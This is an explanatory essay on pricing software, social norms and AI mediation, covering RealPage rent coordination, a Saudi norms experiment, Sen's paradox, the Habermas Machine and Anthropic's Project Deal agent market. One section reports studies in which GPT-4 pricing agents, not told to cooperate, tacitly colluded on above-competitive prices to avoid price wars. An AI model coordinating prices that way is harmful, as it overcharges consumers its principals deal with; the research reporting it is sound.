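The elasticity of demand measures how strongly tenants respond to rent. If it is −3, a building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3% of its tenants. The most profitable mark-up over cost, as a share of the rent, is 1 divided by the size of the elasticity, so here it would be a third. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimate an elasticity of about −3 for a typical building that raises its rent alone. For all the apartment buildings in their data together, it is only −1.3, because tenants cannot escape an increase at all of them by moving next door.

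Much of the dispute over RealPage depends on which elasticity of demand its software used. If it used each building's own elasticity, it helped landlords compete. If it used the elasticity for its customers as a group, it recommended the rents a cartel would choose. Calder-Wang and Kim could not tell from public documents which one the software used.

A recommendation affects rents only if landlords follow it. Managers saw a screen where they could accept the suggested rates or review them. To reject an AIRM recommendation, they had to give a business reason separately for each floor plan. According to the complaint, RealPage also urged customers to switch on automatic acceptance, and its pricing advisers acted as a check on managers who might depart from the suggested rents. The company maintains that landlords are free to change or ignore its advice. Managers reportedly followed it 80 to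 90% of the time, but this high rate doesn't prove much, since they might follow a good independent adviser just as often.

### The case against RealPage

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and in January 2025 they added six landlords, including Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager. They accused the landlords of agreeing to share confidential data and align their rents through RealPage. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, in which it claimed a share of at least 80%.

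The complaint relies heavily on remarks by RealPage's staff and customers. One executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". A landlord praised another RealPage product for using other subscribers' data to suggest rents, and added, "That's classic price fixing." These remarks are good evidence of how RealPage sold its software, but they don't show how much the software raised rents.

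RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025. The law firm Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* explains that the software may use only the landlord's own data and public information to calculate a rent. RealPage may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data are at least a year old, and it may not model areas smaller than a state. It must also change features that help to align rents and accept a court-appointed monitor. The department announced that RealPage must cooperate in the lawsuit against the landlords. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine.

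A group that favours stricter enforcement criticised the Justice Department's deal with RealPage. The government replied that the deal fully resolved the problem (Perlman (2026), *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*), and a judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon (2026), *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). North Carolina continued its own case, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Other landlords have since settled, including Willow Bridge, one of the six in the federal case (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*), and two that the District of Columbia had sued (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

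Renters had brought their own lawsuits. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official website for claims, describes a settlement fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented in a building licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlements in October 2026. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the settlements do not determine whether the software raised rents.

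Stopping the coordination also hurts any landlords who were profiting from it. A unanimity rule protects whichever arrangement is already in place, so tenants could have used it to block the software when it was new, and landlords could have used it to block the settlement twenty years later.

### How much more renters paid

The Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that tenants in buildings using the software paid an extra $70 a month on average, or 4% of their rent, because landlords coordinated. It estimated the total for 2023 at $3.8 billion.

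The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) gives the elasticities behind these figures. The Council took −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all buildings acting as one, both from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. It then interpolated linearly between them using the share of flats priced with the software. If a quarter of a city's flats use one program, the elasticity is about −4.08. The most profitable mark-up is 24.5% of the rent, compared with 20.9% for a building acting alone, so coordination accounts for about 3.7% of the rent. The Council made this kind of calculation for each city, treating LRO's users as a separate group.

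The method assumes that landlords using the same program coordinate, so its result can't be evidence that they do. The Council considered its total a lower bound, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do.

Calder-Wang and Kim tested the assumption. They had yearly data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, about 37,000 of them by 2019. They used press releases, archived websites and social media to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software, and when. Higher rents after adoption would not prove coordination, because the software can also raise rents by helping a landlord notice sooner that demand has risen.

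A recession helps distinguish software that follows demand, which should cut rents faster than a human manager would, from software that coordinates landlords, which should keep rents up. In 2009, rents were about 4% lower in buildings with the software than in comparable buildings without it. From 2015 to 2018 they were 2 to 3% higher, and slightly more flats were empty. The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence that the software tracked the market. The higher rents later don't settle whether it also coordinated landlords, because both kinds of software should raise rents in a boom.

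The two economists therefore compared neighbourhoods. Landlords using a program charged higher rents and had more vacancies where more of the nearby flats were priced with the same program. A YieldStar building's rents would be about 4% higher, and its occupancy about 4 percentage points lower, in a neighbourhood where every other building used YieldStar than in one where none did. Strong local demand is a poor explanation for this pattern because it would have filled the flats, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could still explain it.

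To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters in ten cities choose among flats. From this they calculated the mark-up each landlord would choose if it maximised its own profit, and the one it would choose if all users of the same program maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each mark-up from the actual rent gives two estimates of a landlord's costs. If the assumption behind an estimate is correct, unexplained changes in those costs should be unrelated to how many close competitors a building has. Up to 2017, the assumption of joint profit maximisation fitted the data better for users of YieldStar and for users of LRO, but there was no significant evidence that the two groups coordinated with each other.

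The difference between the two mark-ups averaged $25 a month in 2019, or 1.4% of the rent. Across 4.2 million flats that is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. (Calder-Wang and Kim print $1.5 billion, which does not follow from their monthly figure.)

Newer elasticities would widen the gap between Calder-Wang and Kim's 1.4% and the Council's 4%, raising the Council's result to about 5.5% if a quarter of flats use one program. The estimates also cover different years and places, but the lower figure deserves more trust because Calder-Wang and Kim model individual buildings, while the Council had only city averages. Even at 1.4%, the renters' settlement fund for a seven-year period equals about three and a half months of the extra rent.

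### The case that the software helps renters

Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, defend algorithmic pricing. They round Calder-Wang and Kim's small figure to 1.5% and point out that cartels typically raise prices by at least 10%. They attribute the difference to apartment buildings being nearly full, with average occupancy in the United States at 94.3% in February 2026. If a landlord raises the rent and its rivals have no empty flats, its tenants have nowhere to go, whether or not the landlords coordinate. Competition is therefore already weak, they argue, and coordination adds little.

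They also argue that sharing data can lower rents. A landlord that doesn't know how full its rivals are must charge the same rent whether or not they have vacancies. If it can see that they have vacancies, it will cut its rent to win tenants, and its rivals will respond. Better forecasts have a similar effect. A landlord that is unsure about demand may leave a flat empty in the hope that someone will pay more next month, but a good forecast gives it less reason to wait. On this view the settlement is a mistake, because it forbids the recent local data that landlords need to compete.

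Doane and colleagues derive these results from mathematical models, and two of them have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. The argument about full buildings is a persuasive explanation of why the overcharge is small. The argument about forecasts fits the evidence less well, because it predicts that landlords with the software will have fuller buildings and lower rents, but from 2013 to 2018 they had emptier buildings and higher rents than their competitors.

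A landlord also has no obvious reason to pay for advice to charge more than the rent that is best for it alone. Calder-Wang and Kim cite the economist Joseph Harrington, who argues that a software company should recommend competitive rents because recommending higher ones would put landlords off buying the software. Calder-Wang and Kim answer that recommending coordinated rents might keep existing customers, since the software would seem more valuable as more landlords joined.

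Some of the software's effect on rents may come from landlords pooling information, rather than from ordinary competition or collusion. In theory, pooling information can change rents even if each landlord still pursues only its own profit. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate rents that better information could explain from rents that require landlords to punish anyone who undercuts.

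That distinction matters more to a court than to a tenant. If RealPage's software only followed demand, people who rented in 2009 would have gained from it and people who rented in 2016 would have lost. Someone who did not know when they would need a flat might accept that bargain and later regret it. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right about coordination as well, the average tenant in these buildings paid another $300 a year, which is a significant amount.

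### Pricing programs that nobody told to cooperate

Pricing programs can coordinate prices without being designed to. Calder-Wang and Kim list several ways coordination through RealPage's software could have arisen by accident. For example, a program might estimate how demand responds to its own prices without accounting for competitors' prices. If those tend to rise at the same time, few customers will leave, so the program will recommend higher prices.

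The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple programs could also learn something closer to a cartel's strategy. They had programs compete on price in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices and increasingly chose those that had earned it more profit over time. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the experimenters made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far more than would be practical for most real businesses.

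In a 2024 study, Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the effect at German petrol stations. They could not directly observe which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Doane and colleagues report that margins rose by roughly 28% where two stations competed and both adopted the software. Stations without a local competitor saw no such rise. This contrast is the best part of the evidence, because software that only priced more skilfully should have helped those stations too. Cooperation is worth more to petrol stations than to full apartment buildings, because petrol stations can supply a rival's customers almost at once and full buildings cannot.

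Language models weaken the old objection about slow learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put pricing agents built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, into a market like Calvano's. The instructions told each agent to seek long-run profit and did not mention cooperating. The agents saw past prices and kept written notes on their plans. Within a few hundred rounds, they charged more than competitive prices. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. When the instructions pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The agents' notes suggest that they held back from price cuts partly to avoid a price war.

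Newer work suggests that such coordination is fragile. Doane and colleagues cite two articles, including Jussi Keppo and colleagues' *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), for the view that it requires unusually similar programs. Modest differences in the firms' patience, data or software are enough to end it. This is a good reason to doubt that agents from many different suppliers would come to act as a cartel, but it is less reassuring about a market in which most sellers hire the same agent, as many large American landlords did with RealPage.

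AI agents coordinate without instruction in simulations, but it is much less clear how often they do so in real markets. Calder-Wang and Kim knew of only one earlier field study of algorithmic collusion, the German one, and neither that study nor theirs concerns language models. The rules that RealPage accepted would not necessarily prevent such coordination. They stop its software from using competitors' private data to set a live rent, but Fish and colleagues' agents coordinated with no information about their competitor except its past prices.

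## Saudi husbands who misjudged what other husbands thought

Landlords charged their tenants more when they knew more about each other. Correcting neighbours' mistakes about each other's opinions looks like a safer way to help some people without hurting others, because the neighbours have nobody to overcharge. Economists tried this in Saudi Arabia, where many married men thought their neighbours were more opposed to women working than they really were.

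People can privately favour something and still avoid doing it because they think most others disapprove. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, an idea that dates from 1931. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) gives the example of white Americans in 1968, most of whom greatly overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation.

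### How silence protects a false belief

Suppose a man has 29 neighbours, and his household would gain 50 units of whatever he values if his wife took a job. He would lose 5 units in reputation for each neighbour who disapproves. If he thinks 11 of them disapprove, he expects to lose 55 units, so his wife stays at home. If only 4 actually disapprove, he would lose 20 units and still gain 30 overall.

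The other 25 neighbours could tell him that he is wrong, but each of them also sees wives staying at home and concludes that other men want it that way. Any of them could find out by asking, but a man who asks may reveal his own opinion, so he says nothing.

In a 2020 survey of 703 married Saudi men, 38% said they very rarely discussed with male friends and relatives whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. These men underestimated support for it by an average of 40 percentage points, compared with 4 points among men who discussed it very often. Not discussing the subject may cause the error, or men who expect disapproval may avoid discussing it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

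This coordination failure should be easier to fix than a prisoner's dilemma, because the husband in the example doesn't need an enforceable contract with his neighbours. Once he knows what they think, he does better by letting his wife work, whatever they do.

### The experiment in Riyadh

In October 2017, the three economists and a survey company gathered 500 married men in the conference rooms of a Riyadh hotel. The men were 18 to 35 and had smartphones and at least some college education. Each session brought together about 30 men from one part of the city, and the average man knew 15 of the 29 others. At the time, only about 18% of Saudi women were working or looking for work, and husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked.

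The men answered anonymously on their phones, with every other chair turned around so that nobody could see a neighbour's screen. They answered questions about the minimum wage and unemployment insurance, and also said whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the other 29 had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. Of the men, 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

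The average man mistook the very large majority who agreed with him for a modest one. This is a milder error than pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, in which he would have thought that most of the room disagreed with him. It could still affect what he did, since a man who cares about his reputation may risk the disapproval of four neighbours but not of eleven.

The economists then showed a random half of the men a chart of how everyone in their session had answered. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and registering his wife with an online service that matches Saudi women with employers and sends them job advertisements. Three to five months later, the survey company phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since.

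| | Men who saw no chart | Men who saw the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Registered his wife with the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had an interview for such a job | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife had such a job | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, but the other differences are unlikely to be. The registration rate rose from 21.4% to 33.5% among men who had not overestimated support, and hardly changed among those who had. We would expect this if underestimating support had been holding men back, although Bursztyn and colleagues did not find a statistically significant difference between the two groups' responses.

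The later results depend on a small number of households. The follow-up produced usable answers from 381 men, about 190 in each group, so the interview figures represent roughly 2 wives in one group and 11 in the other. About a quarter of the original men were missing from the follow-up, though they resembled those who remained. The follow-up also relied on husbands' reports about their wives. The registrations are better evidence, because each one required the man to give up a gift card.

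Young, educated men in the capital may not be typical, but a national online survey of about 1,500 married men in the same age group gave similar results. Support was 82%, and 92% of the men underestimated it. To check whether men were giving the answer they thought respectable, the economists showed half of them a list of four statements, including the one about women's work, and asked only how many they agreed with, so no man had to reveal his own view. The other half saw the list without that statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts implied 80% support.

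In early 2020, the economists also tested the information on women. A Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work, either phoning people from home for 200 riyals or interviewing them in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus travel costs. Half of the women heard the result of the national survey before choosing. Among those who heard it, 33% chose the malls and 27% turned up for the work, compared with 18% and 15% of the others.

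### Being allowed to work and being approved of

The survey asked only about a wife's right to take a job. A man can believe that his neighbour's wife has that right and still think less of the neighbour if she uses it. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who were asked the same questions in a later survey, also underestimated support, but that the pattern was markedly different for three questions about how women's work affects the family.

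Some men in the experiment may therefore have replaced one mistaken belief with another, if they took the chart to mean that their neighbours would not judge them. The company went further than the chart, telling the women it was recruiting that most young married men "support women working outside of the home", which is not quite what the men had said.

People are often wrong about others. In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) reviewed 81 papers on subjects from tax evasion to vaccination. More than half of the respondents came close to the truth on only a fifth of the beliefs checked. Most errors about a given subject ran in the same direction, and people made larger errors about groups they did not belong to.

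Corrections usually changed what people believed, but large changes in behaviour often appeared only in studies that measured behaviour immediately afterwards. The Saudi experiment is unusual because it found an effect on job applications months later, but that finding comes from the weaker, self-reported part of the experiment. The Institute for Gender and the Economy says more research is needed on whether information about other people's attitudes would change behaviour outside Saudi Arabia as it did there. Bursztyn and Yang also leave open when correcting such beliefs makes people better off.

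### The men who meant it

Sixty-five of the 500 men did not agree that women should be allowed to work outside the home. At that rate of 13%, the chance that a random group of 30 men contains none who feel this way is 0.87^30, or about 1.5%. Almost any neighbourhood would therefore include someone who might prefer the misunderstanding to continue.

On average, these opponents guessed that 13.4 of the 29 other men in the room supported women's right to work, so they probably thought they were in a narrow majority. A man who believes this can tell his wife that he is only following custom, but once they both know that most of his neighbours disagree with him, he has to defend the restriction as his own choice.

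The chart may have put pressure on some of the husbands who opposed letting women work. Among opponents who did not see it, 10.7% registered their wives for the job service, and the rate was about 11 percentage points higher among those who saw it. With so few men, this difference could be due to chance. If the effect was real, the chart may have persuaded some opponents that women should be allowed to work. Others may have kept their opinion but given in because they did not want to look old-fashioned. A man who changed his mind has not obviously lost anything, but one who gave in is worse off by his own preferences.

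There could also be losers in the job market, since jobs, unlike knowledge of what the neighbours think, are rival goods. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a man who saw the chart might not tell his friends about it until his wife had found work, because their wives would compete with her for the same jobs.

The economists did not ask the wives what they wanted. In a separate national survey from 2010–11, 92% of Saudi women supported women's work outside the home. Most wives would presumably welcome permission to work, but that doesn't show how many wanted a job. The husbands gave the job service their wives' contact details from a hotel conference room, and the experiment did not require them to ask their wives first. A wife who preferred to stay at home might now have to refuse her husband, whereas previously the neighbours' supposed disapproval could have been reason enough not to work.

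The best evidence of a gain comes from the women who were offered a day's work as interviewers, because they chose for themselves. Those who went to the malls earned 40 riyals (about $11) more than those who worked from home. Two thirds of the women who heard the survey result still chose to work from home, for the same pay as before.

### Two readers and one book

Some opponents may object to any wives working, and not just their own wives. A unanimity rule counts that objection too. The economist Amartya Sen showed that respecting such preferences can conflict with personal liberty, even when everyone agrees which of two outcomes is better.

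*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) uses the example of two men and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. Later writers call the men Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd be corrupted by it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

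| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Second choice | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Last choice | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose that each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. This leads to a contradiction:

- Between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude decides, so nobody reading it is better.
- Between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, so Lewd reading it is better.
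- Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by Pareto's standard Prude reading it is better.

Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, so none is best. Sen proved more generally that no rule that works for every possible set of preferences can always follow unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over one personal matter each.

The two men are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. If each does as he likes, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) discusses whether it would be illiberal if they agreed that only Prude would read it. If both men agree freely, it is hard to see whom the agreement wrongs. But Prude would still rather not read the book, so somebody would have to enforce the agreement by checking that he reads it and keeping it away from Lewd,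 which looks much less liberal than making the agreement.

Other critics, Hillinger and Lapham, rejected Sen's definition of liberalism. Sen replied that they had not questioned the theorem itself. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has more recently shown that the conflict can return even if people understand and describe the same events differently.

The conflict is simpler in Riyadh because there is no unanimous preference. Suppose a woman who stays at home wants to work and a neighbour objects. Like the fanatic who wanted heretics punished, he has a veto under a unanimity rule. Her job counts as a gain without losers only if we ignore his objection. If she has the right to decide, she can take the job anyway.

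Saudi custom let a husband decide whether his wife could work, so correcting his beliefs may get her a job without giving her the right to take one. The philosopher Philip Pettit considers people unfree if they depend on someone else's permission, even if that person is generous. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that Pettit's idea of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and faces a version of Sen's paradox.

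### An AI mediator

A chart can show people how many of their neighbours agree with a statement, but not which statement they could all accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used an AI system to look for such statements. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

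The participants, all in the United Kingdom, usually worked in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements from these opinions, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to pick the most widely acceptable drafts. The members then ranked those drafts and wrote private criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, which the members also ranked.

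In 75 groups, the researchers also asked one person to write a statement based on the others' opinions, with a bonus if the group preferred it to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest margin over amateur mediators, who did not get to revise their statements after criticism. Other groups preferred machine statements that took their criticisms into account to ones that ignored them.

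Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The score rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

People in another 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement score did not change. This suggests that most of the disagreement among these British participants was genuine, whereas in Riyadh, learning what their neighbours thought was enough to change what some men did. The comparison is loose because the Riyadh experiment measured behaviour and the British one measured opinions.

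Much of the machine's success seems to have come from wording a compromise. Participants said their view had not changed in 60.3% of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%. Yet in two thirds of rounds, they thought the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had first written. Perhaps the machine wrote better than they did. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it came from a fair process, without fully agreeing with it, which they call "settled disagreement".

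The compromises reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), concludes from the reduced division that some people changed their beliefs, and notes that little research has tested such systems.

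Critics have asked whether agreement is the right goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of deliberation. In the same year, Palomo Hernández argued that choosing what a system maximises already assumes a view of what deliberation is for.

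The Habermas Machine could also create new misunderstandings. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that its users cannot interact with each other directly. They learn about the group mainly from the statements the machine writes, so a smooth statement could make them think the others agree more than they do, the opposite of the mistake in Riyadh. An older system called Pol.is carries less of this risk. Its users vote on each other's comments and see which groups voted alike, which is closer to the chart the Saudi men saw.

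*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their users' behalf, because few people have time to keep reading and replying. Many more people could then take part, but they would learn less about one another unless their representatives reported back. To test whether any of these systems removes misunderstandings, researchers could ask people to guess each other's opinions, as the economists did in Saudi Arabia, before and after using it.

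Even if everyone endorses a statement, some may not accept a policy based on it. Tessler and colleagues also tried the machine with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. A government that relaxed its asylum policy because of this result would still lack the support of almost half the participants.

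## AI agents that bargain for their users

Negotiators misjudge each other much as the Saudi husbands did. Suppose a woman selling her piano wants it gone by the first of the month because she is moving, and the buyer wants it by then for his daughter's birthday. Each assumes the other would rather wait, so they compromise on the fifteenth, even though both would have preferred the first.

Psychologists call this a lose-lose agreement. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and concluded that such agreements are pervasive. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Negotiators learned more as they talked, but a substantial number never noticed when both sides wanted the same thing.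 Expecting opposed interests and missing shared ones appeared to be unrelated errors, so correcting one may not correct the other.

An AI agent that negotiates for its user could avoid both errors by asking about every point at issue and checking for matches. When it finds one, there is a gain and nobody loses. But the piano seller has a reason to hide from the buyer's agent how badly she wants the early date, because the buyer might then ask for a discount.

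### What secrecy costs

That reason for silence limits what any negotiator can achieve. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller with one object and one possible buyer. Each knows their own value for the object but can only guess the other's. Either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose, and nobody else puts in money. If the two ranges of possible values overlap, no bargaining rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

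Suppose the object is a used bicycle, and each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be 1/6 of $100, or $16.67 per pair. (That average includes the half of all pairs in which the seller values the bicycle more, so there is nothing to gain.) Under the best possible rules, a sale takes place only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. If d is the gap between their values as a fraction of $100, the average gain is then

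∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64.

That is $14.06 per pair, or about 84% of the full amount. The factor 1 − d accounts for large gaps being rarer than small ones. About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but those are the ones with the smallest gains.

Simple rules can reach this limit. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a game in which each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. When each side bargains as well as it can against the other, the seller asks for two thirds of her value plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of his value plus $8.33. If the seller values the bicycle at $40 and the buyer values it at $60, she asks for $51.67 and he offers $48.33, so they miss a sale that would have made them $20 better off in total. If he valued it at $70, he would offer $55 and they would trade at $53.33.

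More elaborate rules can't do better, because getting honest reports and completing every worthwhile sale requires a subsidy. Imagine a mediator who asks both people what the item is worth to them and arranges a sale whenever the buyer's value is higher. If the price depends on what they report, the seller will exaggerate and the buyer will understate. The mediator can prevent this by charging the buyer only what the seller reported and paying the seller what the buyer reported, so that neither can improve their own price by lying. But if the item is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $60, and the mediator is $20 short. The shortfall always equals the whole gain from the sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, in this example, no honest scheme that completes every worthwhile sale needs a smaller subsidy on average. They also show that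 a mediator who gets honest reports could reproduce the outcome of any other way of bargaining, so the limit also applies to haggling, sealed offers and any method an AI company might invent.

### Which losses a cleverer agent can remove

The people in this example already calculate perfectly, so agents that calculate better would not recover the missing 16%. An agent can help people who bargain less well, though this help doesn't make it safe for them to reveal their limits. It can find a buyer the seller would never have met, notice that both sides want the piano moved early, and keep talking when a tired or insulted human would have walked out.

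The theorem depends on assumptions that technology might change. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, it assumes that traders cannot prove what an object is worth to them. AI agents might be able to show each other their instructions, but a user who expects her agent to reveal her limit has a reason to give it a false one. An agent that worked out her limit from her bank records and private messages would be harder to fool, but she would then lose whatever she gained by keeping the limit secret.

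Starting from shared ownership also removes the obstacle. Suppose the two people own half the bicycle each, as a separating couple might. In the scheme from the lecture notes, both report a value, and whoever reports more pays the other a third of that value for the other half. Neither knows whether they will buy or sell, so the temptation to exaggerate balances the temptation to understate, and the bicycle always goes to the person who values it more. Coase's argument that people would reach an efficient result from any starting point fails when information is private, because the result then depends on who owned the bicycle at the start.

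Both people gain on average under this scheme, so it has no losers before the fact, but one of them can still lose once the deal is done. If one person values the whole at $40 and the other at $50, the first gives up a half share worth $20 to them and receives $16.67.

### A market run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, the company's AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Anthropic gave each participant $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised items, made offers and closed deals on the office's messaging system without consulting anyone.

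Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants did not know how the markets differed or which one was real until they had answered a survey about the results. In the real market, which used only Opus, agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

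The $4,000 is what people paid, and we can't work out from it how much they gained. A lamp that sells for $20 might be worth $19 to the seller and $21 to the buyer, or $5 and $60. In the survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service, so many presumably thought they had gained something. Anthropic did not run a market in which people haggled for themselves, so we don't know whether the agents did better than their users would have.

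Because chance decided who got which model in the mixed markets, the experiment does give good evidence on what a stronger agent is worth:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Fairness rating of deals (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05, compared with 4.06 for Haiku |

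The median price was only $12, so a difference of $2.50 is considerable. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because they cover only completed sales, and Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

Users hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Users also couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard, since aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions did affect how their agents performed.

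The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, trading with colleagues and spending the company's money. One told Claude that he wanted his co-workers to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder and be less satisfied with the results, and companies might design their agents to exploit everyone else's.

### Who lost to the stronger model

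Only the all-Opus market was real, so nobody actually lost money by having Haiku. But we can work out who would have lost if a mixed market had been real. Suppose a seller would take $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $30, and two Opus agents would agree on $20. If Anthropic's average price effects apply to this sale and simply add up, the results are:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
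|---|---|---|---|---|
| No market | No market | No sale | $0 | $0 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.45 | $12.45 | $7.55 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.32 | $7.32 | $12.68 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.77 | $9.77 | $10.23 |

A buyer with Haiku is $7.55 better off than with no market and $2.45 worse off than with an agent as good as the seller's. Whether he has lost depends on what the sale is compared with. If the lamp would otherwise go unsold, the sale is a gain without losers even when the agents are unequal. But if people already trade through equal agents and the seller upgrades to a stronger one, the buyer loses. Anthropic's survey suggests that he wouldn't notice, so he wouldn't object, and a unanimity rule that relies on objections would allow the upgrade.

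The total gain in the example is always $20, because the better agent only moves the price. To that extent, a stronger agent is a positional good, since its value depends on which agent the other side has. Suppose Opus costs each side an extra dollar per deal. The buyer and the seller each do better by paying, whatever the other does, because each gains more than $2 from the upgrade. If both pay, each ends up with $9, which is less than if both had kept Haiku. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the money they lose goes to the company that sells the upgrade.

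A better agent might instead create gains by completing sales that a weaker one would miss. The two extra deals per Opus user seem to support this, but some of those deals may have gone to Opus users instead of Haiku users. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, with 186 in the real market, where every agent was Opus, and an average of about 199 in the other three. Unless the other all-Opus market was exceptionally busy, the mixed markets produced at least as many deals as the real one. That would be surprising if Haiku agents were missing many sales that Opus agents would have made, which suggests that much of the advantage of Opus came at the expense of Haiku users.

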